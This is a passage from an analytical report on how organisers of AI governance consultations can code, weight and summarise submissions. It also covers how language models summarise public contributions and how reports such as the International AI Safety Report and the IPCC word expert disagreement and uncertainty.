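Coders can take their labels from the organisers' themes or draw them from a sample of submissions. The organisers' themes make it easy to compare submissions with the programme, but they leave out subjects the organisers overlooked. At the Geneva session on opportunities, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer pointed out that the session's title did not mention the environment. PNAI's list of missing subjects included intellectual property and the concentration of the AI market. Coders can avoid most of this problem by starting with the official themes and adding labels from a sample.

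**Coding a sample twice.** Two people then label the same sample without consulting each other. The percentage of points on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because they would agree on some points even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

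Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 points calls for binding rules. Both answer yes for 40 points and no for another 40. They disagree about the remaining 20, with each coder answering yes for 10 of them. Their observed agreement is 80%. Each coder answered yes half the time, so by chance both would answer yes for 25% of points (0.5 × 0.5) and no for another 25%. The expected agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders got 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This counts as moderate agreement on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, although the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary.

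The correction makes a big difference for rare labels. Suppose two coders each apply the label "wants a pause in AI development" to ten points out of 100, but never to the same point. They still agree on the 80 points that neither labelled. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is about −0.1. An 80% agreement rate would look respectable in a methods note, even though the coders never agreed on which points asked for a pause. Publishing kappa for each important label is therefore better than publishing one figure for the whole exercise.

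**Settling differences.** The coders discuss their disagreements, rewrite any unclear definitions, and test the new code book on a fresh sample. A third person can decide the cases they cannot resolve. They should publish the kappa calculated before the discussion, since they will agree on almost everything afterwards. A high kappa means only that the coders agreed with each other, and two colleagues from the same secretariat may misread a submission in the same way.

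### The UN's consultations in 2026

The UN consulted governments and other groups between January and June 2026 through thematic, regional and online meetings, and invited written submissions. The UN's *FAQ* gives a total of 1,532 "unique" submissions from organisations and individuals. In a July announcement carried by IT-Online, the UN reported among its main results that governments put capacity-building first, most other groups put safety first, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue.

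The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduced the form's questions in its submission. Contributors could select up to four of the seven themes in the resolution, in no particular order, so a theme that came "first" was probably the one that most members of a group selected, rather than the one they ranked highest. PNAI, for example, explained its choice of both safety and capacity-building, so its submission would add one to the total for each.

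Governments and other groups may therefore differ less than the announcement implies. Suppose that 90% of governments selected capacity-building and 88% selected safety, while 88% of companies selected capacity-building and 90% selected safety. The UN could truthfully report that the two groups selected different themes most often, even though their answers were nearly identical. Readers need the percentages for each group to know how large the gap was.

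The form also covered priorities for "active engagement by your entity", which may differ from what a respondent thinks the world should do first. The OECD wrote that its selection reflected what it could contribute. A government department that runs training programmes might likewise choose capacity-building because that is its job, even if it considers safety more urgent.

Such details disappear when other people repeat a result. In their briefing for the July discussion, Tanner and colleagues first write that "most other groups" ranked safety first, as the UN had. In a later discussion question, they change this to "nearly every other stakeholder group".

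The UN called continuity an "area of consensus", but only 500 of the 1,532 submissions asked for the Dialogue to continue. None of the 11 questions that the OECD reproduced asked about this, so these contributors raised the subject unprompted, which is a sign of real support. However, it does not show what the other contributors thought, and the UN would have been safer writing that "about a third of submissions asked for the process to continue".

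The announcement does not include the counts for each group or describe how staff coded the free-text answers. However, the UN has posted the submissions, so outside researchers can code a sample and compare their results with the official ones. They would need to know which submissions the UN included. For instance, PNAI's is dated 7 May, a week after the deadline.

### How weighting changes the result

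Even perfect coding leaves open how much each submission should count. Take an invented consultation with 100 submissions, in which every contributor names one top priority:

| Group | Submissions | Put safety first | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Companies | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Governments | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 63 | 63% |

If every submission counts equally, 63% put safety first. If the three groups count equally, the figure is the average of their percentages, (75 + 60 + 20)/3, or about 52%. Among governments alone it is 20%. Each figure is correct, but each justifies a different sentence:

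- **63%:** "Most submissions put safety first." The drafter should add that civil society sent 60 of the 100.
- **52%:** "Averaged across the three groups, support for putting safety first was about half." The drafter cannot turn this into "most participants", because one government's submission now counts as much as four from civil society.
- **20%:** "Three of the 15 governments that replied put safety first." The numbers are better than the percentage here, since one more government would have raised it to 27%.

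The right weighting depends on the purpose of the summary. Counting only governments makes sense if readers want to know which proposals states might adopt. Weighting each group equally suits a forum that promises them an equal voice. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the UN for something like this when it called for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". Counting every submission equally is the simplest method, but it gives the most weight to whichever group sends the most submissions.

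The result of weighting groups equally also depends on how the organisers define them. If they merge civil society and companies into one "non-state" group, 60 of its 85 submissions (71%) put safety first. Averaging that with the governments' 20% gives about 45%, so the narrow majority for safety disappears even though the submissions are the same. Organisers should therefore define the groups before they see the results, and publish each group's figures alongside any combined total.

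### Copies and coalitions

Campaigns can distort a count by asking supporters to send the same letter. If 50 people in the invented consultation sent identical letters that put capacity-building first, the share of submissions that put safety first would fall from 63% to 42%. Weighting the groups equally would do little to prevent this, because if the organisers classed the letters as civil society submissions, the average across groups would still fall from 52% to 40%.

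When a campaign produces 50 copies of the same letter, a reasonable solution is to count the text once when listing arguments and report the number of senders separately. The copies add no new arguments, and their number may reflect how well the campaign is organised more than opinion in general, but discarding them would be unfair to people who cared enough to send them. Software can easily find identical letters, but someone still has to decide how to treat those in which the sender has changed a paragraph. The UN's word "unique" implies that its staff removed duplicates, but the FAQ does not explain what they counted as a duplicate.

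Coalitions create the opposite problem. At least ten organisations, including Research ICT Africa and the Media Foundation for West Africa, signed one submission from the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026). If the organisers count it once, these groups lose influence because they cooperated. For an earlier UN process, the Global Digital Compact, the Future of Life Institute collected views from other organisations over three rounds in March 2023 and combined them in *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence*. Counting such a text 25 times would assume that every organisation supported every line. Organisers can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting both the number of texts and the number of signatories.

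Governments also form coalitions. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China spoke for more than 130 countries. Its statement did not mention human rights, as EJIL: Talk! noted, but Uruguay, a member of the group, raised them in its own statement. A drafter who treated the group's statement as each member's complete view would misstate Uruguay's position. It is better to look for members' separate statements first, and to treat the group's text as evidence only of what its members were willing to say together.

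### Language and silence

PNAI listed people who do not speak English among those missing from global discussions of AI, and named language barriers as one cause. When they do reply, translation can change how a coder labels their answers. Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security. A coder who reads only an English translation cannot tell whether the respondent was worried about accidents, cyberattacks or both. At least one coder should therefore read the original, and the code book should allow for answers that mean both.

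The views of people who sent nothing are the hardest to count. Some never heard about the consultation, and others lacked the time or saw no point in replying. Submissions take effort, and the people who send them tend to have strong opinions or write them as part of their job, so organisers cannot treat submissions as a poll, however many arrive.

A survey with a representative sample deals with this problem. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the country's demographics what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. Participants ranked statements and could add their own. The results are a much better guide to American opinion than any number of submissions, but they leave out the rest of the world. Few members of the public can also offer the technical detail that a specialist group can, so organisers who want arguments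 as well as a measure of public support need to collect submissions and run a survey.

Organisers can identify which governments did not reply by checking the replies against the list of the UN's 193 member states. In the invented consultation, the 15 governments that replied would be about 8% of the member states. Organisers can publish the number of replies from each region and contact the missing governments before drafting begins.

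## Summarising many contributions with language models

Reading and labelling 1,532 submissions by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take one person about 13 weeks, and a second coder would need the same amount of time. A language model can process them in hours. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that models can replace the teams who read, sort and condense thousands of contributions. Each extra contribution then requires computing time instead of labour, and the price of a given quality of output has been falling roughly tenfold a year. The paper also warns that the summaries often under-represent minority views.

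### Transcripts and consultations

Some organisers already use models to record what people said. The United Nations transcript of a press event at the Geneva Dialogue has an identifier beginning "gemini-3-flash", the name of a Google model, which suggests that the model produced it. Errors in a transcript carry over into summaries based on it. In the UN transcript of the opening session, Guterres announces four priorities but goes from "First, safety" to "Red lines" and then to "Third, capacity", without the word "second". He may have skipped the word, or the software may have lost it. In either case, a model that followed his numbering could file the second priority, on human rights, under safety. Session reports that draw on transcripts, such as Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), can contain the same kind of error.

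Canada's industry ministry, ISED, used language models to analyse a consultation on its national AI strategy. Its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that over 11,300 participants sent more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions in October 2025. Four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, identified common themes in the responses, and human reviewers "validated and refined" the results. The ministry used the same approach for 32 reports from an expert task force. It described the outcome as unbiased and said the process was months faster than traditional methods.

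The speed is plausible, but ISED gave readers little information to judge whether the result was unbiased. The summary has hardly any figures on how many people held each view. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the ministry wanted the system to categorise at least 90% of responses successfully, but did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success. Even at 90%, the system could misfile about 6,500 responses, and these errors might not be spread evenly. If 2% of responses raised a particular point and the system missed all of them, it could still be right 98% of the time.

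BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counted keywords in the responses. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. ISED had written that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, without saying how evenly. Keyword counts are crude, since a company complaining that privacy rules were too strict would count as worried about harm. But BetaKit explained its method, so readers know what the figures measure.

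The expert reports allow a closer comparison because the ministry published all of them. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that the experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. In his reading, the government's summary presented this dispute as agreement on the importance of trust. The summary reports "broad consensus" on modernising government procurement, but Geist says it avoids some experts' harsher argument that grants shield firms from market discipline.

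Geist used two chatbots to compare the documents, so his own account could contain similar errors. The models may have softened the experts' advice, or officials may have done so when they "refined" the models' output. ISED could settle the question by publishing the models' first drafts.

### The DeliberationBank study

To measure how well models summarise public opinion, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank. They revised the paper in 2026. The study had four stages:

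1. The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, and these 3,000 people wrote down their opinions. Five questions asked them to take a side, for instance on whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed their lives.
2. Five models summarised sets of these opinions, producing 750 summaries.
3. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions. They then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions and compared it with a second summary.
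4. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of these judgements to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models.

The researchers built their own judge because ordinary models' ratings matched people's poorly. They measured the match using a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for off-the-shelf models never exceeded 0.4, a level at which one set of scores accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on one dimension, representativeness.

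DeliberationJudge did better, averaging about 0.48, but only on the ten original questions. The researchers also tested it on two new questions, about school phone bans and flexible working. The table gives its rank correlation with human ratings, which compares the order of the scores.

| Dimension | What raters judged | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Whether the summary reflects their own view | 0.47 | 0.20 |
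| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it | 0.38 | 0.23 |

A secretariat therefore could not trust this judge's scores for a debate on AI governance without first collecting human ratings on that subject.

On DeliberationJudge's scale from 0 to 1, the 18 models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 across the four dimensions, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

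To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about AI in people's lives. The researchers had rescaled the ratings, so 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point out of five, which is enough to notice.

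They then extended the analysis to all ten questions, using software to pick out unusual opinions. The average gap was 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point, and was similar for every model. When they picked opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001, so chance does not explain the result.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is unfair. A good summary gives more space to a view that 700 people hold than to one that 30 hold, so some difference is expected. The scores also come from DeliberationJudge, whose scores agree only moderately with people's. The prompt was for an "overall summary" and did not mention minority views, so a more specific prompt might have reduced the gap. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

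The paper is inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. Its introduction lists sensitivity to order among the findings, but the experiment in its appendix does not support this. The researchers gave two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether comments near the beginning or end were better represented. The scores fluctuated without a consistent pattern, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting. The experiment deserves more weight than the introduction, although it covered only two models and two questions and cannot rule out an effect elsewhere.

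The study's participants were all in the United States and gave personal opinions, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI, such as tipping and influencers. A government's submission, by contrast, may run to ten pages, attach conditions to its support, and use wording that several ministries disputed. The study gives good reason to expect that models will also neglect rare views in expert and diplomatic debates, but not that the gap will be the same size.

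A rare view can also matter more in diplomacy than in a public survey, where an opinion held by one person in 193 is marginal. If only one of the UN's 193 member states holds a view, that state could be the United States, which has the most AI computing power.

### The Habermas Machine

In an earlier experiment, run in 2023 and published in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to look for common ground among participants. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) puts the number of participants at 5,734, all UK residents. One model wrote possible group statements from participants' opinions, and a second predicted how far each person would endorse them. Participants criticised the draft statement, and the system revised it.

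*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups were also less divided afterwards, and participants approved more of the system's statements after it revised them in response to their criticism.

Later researchers questioned whether the system had the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites evidence that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that although the system saves the mediator's time, participants still have to read, write and come back.

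Volpe's objection is the most serious one for a chair's summary, because readers need to know what people would not endorse as well as what they would. The Habermas Machine included minority criticisms in its revised statements, but it still searched for text that most people would endorse.

### Working out positions before writing

One way to stop a model from smoothing over a dispute is to settle what people said before asking it to write. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on film reviews. About 40% of the films had critics who took opposite views of at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. The method has three steps:

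1. **Extract:** a model turns each review into a list of aspects and opinions, such as "plot: negative".
2. **Merge:** a mathematical rule looks for the combination of opinions that disagrees least with the reviews overall. If several combinations tie, it averages them.
3. **Write:** a model puts each merged opinion into words and then joins the sentences into a paragraph. It no longer has to decide which opinions to include.

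The researchers compared this method with asking a model to combine all the reviews directly. GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 1 to 10. The small model LLaMA-3B's score for covering the critics' opinions rose from 1.45 to 6.89, while the score of Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.13. Adding the merging step to the direct method lowered GPT-5's score for showing contrasts between critics from 6.66 to 5.35. The method therefore helps an organiser who has to use a small model, perhaps to keep confidential submissions on its own computers, more than it helps one with access to a leading system.

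A model produced these scores, and DeliberationBank gives reason to treat such ratings with caution. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and saw similar patterns, though they hoped one method would do best.

Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting, but whether it works as one depends on how the rule combines disagreements. Suppose 70 submissions support a licence for developers of the most capable models and 30 oppose it. If the rule adds up the disagreements, "support" conflicts with 30 submissions and "oppose" with 70, so the result is "support" and doesn't reflect the 30 opposing submissions. If the rule uses only the worst disagreement with any single submission, the two positions tie and the result is "mixed". But the result would also be "mixed" if 99 submissions supported the licence and one opposed it.

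A secretariat can avoid both problems by giving the writing model the counts, 70 and 30, instead of a merged position. This is close to hand coding, except that a model does the labelling. The labels must include conditional support, because a government that accepts licences only for foreign developers fits neither "support" nor "oppose". Policy submissions also lack the short list of shared aspects that nearly all film reviews discuss.

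### Choosing statements under a fairness rule

Organisers can also print a small selection of contributors' statements unedited, but choosing them fairly is difficult. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several selection methods, including some based on justified representation, a rule from voting theory.

Suppose *n* people take part and the organisers can print *k* statements. Justified representation requires that in any group of at least *n/k* people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member approves of one of the printed statements.

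With 1,000 contributors and ten statements, the threshold is 100 people. Suppose 600 contributors approve of the same ten statements about training and access to computers, and another 120 approve only of a statement calling for a pause in AI development. If the organisers print the ten most popular statements, the 600 get all ten places. This breaks the rule, because the 120 people who share a view are above the threshold, yet none of them approves of anything on the list.

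A simple method always satisfies the rule. The organisers pick the statement with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approves of it, and repeat the process with the people who remain. Suppose that after ten rounds, 100 people remained who all approved of the same statement. That statement was available in every round, so each statement picked must have had the approval of at least 100 of the people remaining, or the organisers would have picked theirs instead. But ten such picks would have covered all 1,000 contributors, so no such group could remain.

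The rule is still weak, since a whole group can count as represented when only one member approves of a chosen statement. If 21 of the 120 people who want a pause also approved of a statement about training, the organisers could print that statement and leave out the pause, because the other 99 would fall just below the threshold. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns each contributor to one of the chosen statements, with 100 people to each, so that a few popular statements can't represent everyone.

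Hafid and colleagues also required that the chosen statements not be near-duplicates. They tested the methods on data from Remesh, an online discussion platform that the UN has used in peacebuilding. No method was best on every measure, but theirs gave the best compromise between proportional representation and variety when the organisers wanted about five statements or fewer.

These methods all require organisers to know who approves of which statements, which they cannot learn from written submissions. Remesh asks participants to vote on a few of each other's statements and uses software to predict the other votes. The guarantee then applies to predicted approvals, which may be wrong. The threshold also leaves small groups unprotected. If the 193 UN member states voted on statements and the organisers chose ten, a view would need the support of 20 governments to be guaranteed a place. A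 position held only by the United States would have no such guarantee, so a drafter would have to add it separately.

### Checks a secretariat can run

Before relying on a model, a secretariat can test it on the actual submissions and publish the results with the prompt.

Shuffling the submissions shows whether their order affects the summary. Models can produce different summaries from the same input, so staff should first run the model five times without changing anything and list the points in each summary. They should then run it on five shuffled versions and list the points again. If a point appears every time in the original order but only twice after shuffling, its position in the file probably helped it get into the summary.

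Staff can also plant a minority view in a test copy of the submissions. They add a point that no contributor raised, in several different wordings, to 1%, 5% or 10% of the submissions, then run the model ten times at each level and count how often the point appears in the summaries. A person should do the counting, because models' ratings matched people's poorly in DeliberationBank, and should also check that the summaries describe the point correctly. Finding the point in all ten summaries is encouraging but not proof that the model includes it reliably, because a model that includes it only 74% of the time would still include it in all ten about one time in twenty.

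Tracing the sources catches claims that the submissions do not support. Staff number every paragraph in the submissions and instruct the model to list the relevant numbers after each sentence of its summary. A person then reads those paragraphs, since models sometimes cite text that does not support the claim. The reader also checks the quantifiers. If "many contributors" rests on four submissions out of 1,532, the drafter should write "four". Tracing cannot reveal what the model left out, so staff also have to look in the summary for each point made in the submissions, as they would when auditing a finished text.

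## Putting a disagreement into words

Once a drafter knows who holds which views, and roughly how many people hold each, they have to choose among seven main ways to describe a disputed point. Reviewers may change the wording later, but they will be reacting to the drafter's choice.

| Option | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people who hold the view | Can check the claim and see who has an interest in it | Candour, because people speak more carefully when they expect to see their names |
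| Report the view without names | Hears points that people make only in private | Any way to check who made the point |
| Add a quantifier, such as "many" | A rough idea of how much support the view had | The actual number, and the reasons behind the view |
| State both sides with their reasons | Learns why people disagree and what evidence might settle it | The size of each side, unless the drafter adds it |
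| Move to a more general claim | Learns what the opponents have in common | The dispute itself |
| Narrow the scope | More depth on the remaining questions | Any account of the dispute, though an honest drafter will mention the limit |
| Leave the view out | A shorter text | Any sign that someone raised it |

### Claims without an owner

The UK government's summaries of the Bletchley roundtables rarely attribute claims. The one on misuse states that GPT-4 and similar systems "make it slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. This could be based on a study, a company's private test or one participant's guess, and readers in 2023 had no way of finding out which. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of the assessment commissioned at Bletchley, later described early research in which people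 who had only the internet found information about bioweapons about as often as people who also had a 2023 chatbot. That doesn't refute the biological part of the summary's claim, since "slightly" allows for a very small effect.

Other unattributed claims are opinions. The summary of the roundtable on national policy states that regulation and innovation "do not sit at opposite ends of the spectrum". This is one side of a long-running argument, but a reader could easily think all the participants agreed with it.

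The word "we" is similarly unclear. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, a roundtable summary has no parties, so "we" could mean the chair, the people in the room or humanity. The scientists' roundtable reported that "We need to discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly". The discussion had presumably been heated, but the summary omits both sides' arguments.

Hedges can also make it unclear how much support an idea had. The loss-of-control roundtable's suggestion of a pause used three: "may be suitable", "may include" and "potentially". One person might have proposed a pause while everyone else objected, or the whole room might have thought it worth considering. The hedges show doubt about the proposal, but readers can't tell how many people shared that doubt unless the summary gives a number.

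Vagueness is harder to excuse in expert assessments, because the writers have months to work on the text. In the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". It is clear who "they" are, since the report lists its 96 experts by name. The admission also keeps each of them from seeming to endorse every line. But it does not identify the questions, so readers have to look for the disagreements chapter by chapter.

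Summaries mostly attribute disagreements to unnamed camps. On whether people could lose control of AI within the next several years, Bengio reported that some experts "consider it implausible", some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. This sentence covers the full range of opinion and gives one camp's reason. But it describes the camps in clauses of similar length, which suggests that they are similar in size, when the real split could be 5, 5 and 86 people. It is also unclear whether the "experts" are the report's contributors or the whole field.

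The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not mention the three camps. It states that current systems lack the capabilities for such a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. It still gives two sides on jobs. Some economists expect new work to make up for job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

The 2026 contributors also "differ on some points", wording as mild as a sentence in the 2025 introduction. The disagreement sounds smaller than the year before because a stronger sentence, on the 2025 page describing the report, has gone. The new edition covered fewer subjects, which may have left less to disagree about, or an editor may have shortened the page. The change in wording therefore doesn't show that the experts had moved closer together.

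### Agreeing on marginal risk

Drafters often deal with a dispute by finding a broader statement that both sides accept. The chair of the Bletchley roundtable on responsible scaling reported "continuing debate" about how far developers should increase AI capabilities, "but agreement that we must be prepared for the risks". Such a statement tells the reader very little if hardly anyone would deny it, and hardly anyone thinks the world should be unprepared for risks. The chair did, however, mention the debate in the same sentence.

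A general claim is more useful when it states an agreement on how to settle the question. The 2025 Safety Report has a good example on open-weight models. Bengio wrote that "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging openness by its marginal risk, the extra risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing alternatives. "Consensus" here has its scientific meaning. Supporters and opponents of releasing models can both accept this principle because it doesn't specify how large the extra risk is.

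The 2025 edition's evidence on the size of the risk was mixed. The early chatbot studies found little extra danger from biological weapons, but several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had greatly increased the production of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Bengio concluded that there is "no single correct answer" on regulating open models, since governments and institutions have different priorities.

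Anyone who accepts the agreement can no longer oppose a release just because the model is dangerous, if people can already do the same damage with other tools. But the agreement doesn't specify which tools to compare the model with. The 2025 report compares open models with "closed models or other technologies" in one place, while the example in its list of definitions is technology that does not involve AI.

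Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, 3% with a closed model and 4% with an open one. Releasing the open model adds three percentage points compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the closed model. Two experts who accept the principle and agree on every measurement could still reach opposite conclusions if they use different baselines.

The 2025 edition also warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the attacker's chance by half a percentage point, the total increase would be five points, even though no single release looked alarming. Bengio therefore wanted companies or regulators to decide first how much risk they would tolerate overall.

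A year later, the wording was much more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk "one approach" and describes it as "complex in practice". It keeps the warning about small increases, but its section on open models no longer mentions a consensus or the lack of a single correct answer. The section does state firmly that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks" and that their tests should allow for attackers retraining a model to remove its protections.

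Support for marginal risk may have weakened between the two editions, or the 2025 wording may have been too strong. The 2025 edition cited three sources for the consensus, but neither edition cited a survey of experts on the point, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

### Putting a dispute out of scope

The first *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) avoided many arguments by covering only technical safety research, "excluding AI policy research". More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting behind it, including staff from OpenAI, Meta and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has called for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They were unlikely to agree on whether companies should pause, but they could agree that tests for dangerous capabilities need to improve.

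The group handled this limit well by stating it openly and adding that technical solutions are "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety, so readers should not mistake the research list for a complete plan. It took the same approach to contested terms such as "artificial general intelligence", defining them for use in the text without claiming that its definitions were better than anyone else's.

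Even so, a list of technical research reflects assumptions about policy. Tegmark and colleagues called for work on "red lines", meaning measurable thresholds that show when a system has become too dangerous. The text doesn't address whether a company whose system crosses one has to stop, because that is a policy question. Someone who thinks development should stop now would also object that most of the list assumes it will continue.

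The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The writers reasoned that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, would deal with the wider effects.

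Splitting the work like this is sensible, but it affects the dispute over whether catastrophe or present harm should come first, because the report no longer covers several of the best-documented present harms. A minister's adviser who reads only this edition could conclude that scientists have stopped worrying about discrimination, when the writers had left the subject to others. The drafter can reduce this risk by listing the excluded subjects on the first page of the summary rather than in a footnote, which few readers read.

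An omitted view is harder to notice than a scope limit. Readers usually discover the omission only by comparing two documents, which is how they can tell that the pause raised at a Bletchley roundtable was missing from the next day's Chair's Summary.

### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to solve part of this problem by giving its words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two separate scales.

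**Confidence** describes how far authors trust a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The levels deliberately have no percentages attached.

**Likelihood** describes how probable an outcome is, and each term has a numerical range:

| Term | Probability |
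|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

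A coin toss shows why the panel needs both scales. Heads is "about as likely as not", and everyone can have very high confidence in that statement because the evidence is overwhelming. Under the guidance, authors may not use the same phrase for an outcome nobody knows anything about. They should give the ratings for evidence and agreement instead.

These rules would have helped describe the disagreement among the three camps on loss of control. If expert opinion runs from "implausible" to "likely" and there is little direct evidence, the IPCC would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. Policymakers could then see that more research might change the assessment.

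The guidance also covers claims that depend on a condition. Authors should judge separately how certain the condition is and how certain the result would be if the condition were met. Otherwise, a reader of the invented sentence "If companies let AI agents run power grids, serious failures are likely" may remember that serious failures are likely and forget that companies may never hand over a grid.

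Bommasani admires this system because it lets scientists report disagreement "without forcing artificial consensus" and describe alternative interpretations that a smaller group supports. But it takes readers a lot of effort to follow. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticised the panel's work on climate impacts for making readers keep track of terms for probability, evidence and agreement, plus another scale that combined the last two.

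A chair's summary could also define its terms on the first page, for example "most" as more than half of speakers and "some" as fewer than a quarter. It cannot use the likelihood scale itself, because a discussion among ministers does not produce probabilities.

### How people read "very likely"

Even when the words are defined, readers may not follow the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, they estimated the probability its authors meant and the lowest and highest probabilities it could mean.

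People in one group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time with a click, but only 6% of them gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 3% in a group without the table. Across "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the table raised the share of correct ranges from 6% to 13.5%.

The test was strict, because someone who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 99% would fail it despite having roughly the right idea. Two thirds of the people with the table were partly right in this way. The result for "very unlikely" is more worrying, because 52% of the people with the table gave a range entirely above 10%. A minister who read "very unlikely" that way in a sentence about an AI catastrophe would think the danger greater than the scientists did.

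*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that followed in 2014, in which Budescu and three colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Half of the design repeated the existing system, with the words in the text and a table to look them up in. The other half put the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below gives the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions.

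| Term | Words, with a separate table | Words and numbers together |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the match between readers' interpretations and the intended meanings for the two most extreme terms, which matter most in a debate about catastrophe. It also made interpretations more similar across languages, a clear advantage for a UN text. Even with the numbers, people still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

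One reason may be that people adjust the figure to fit what they already believe. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, an article by FERN, an American news organisation that covers food and the environment, relayed this explanation from one of the study's authors. It also reported that 27% of people understood the terms as intended, rising to 40% when numbers were included. Those figures are the averages of the columns above, but they are shares of estimates, not of people. The same person might have read "likely" correctly and "very likely" wrongly.

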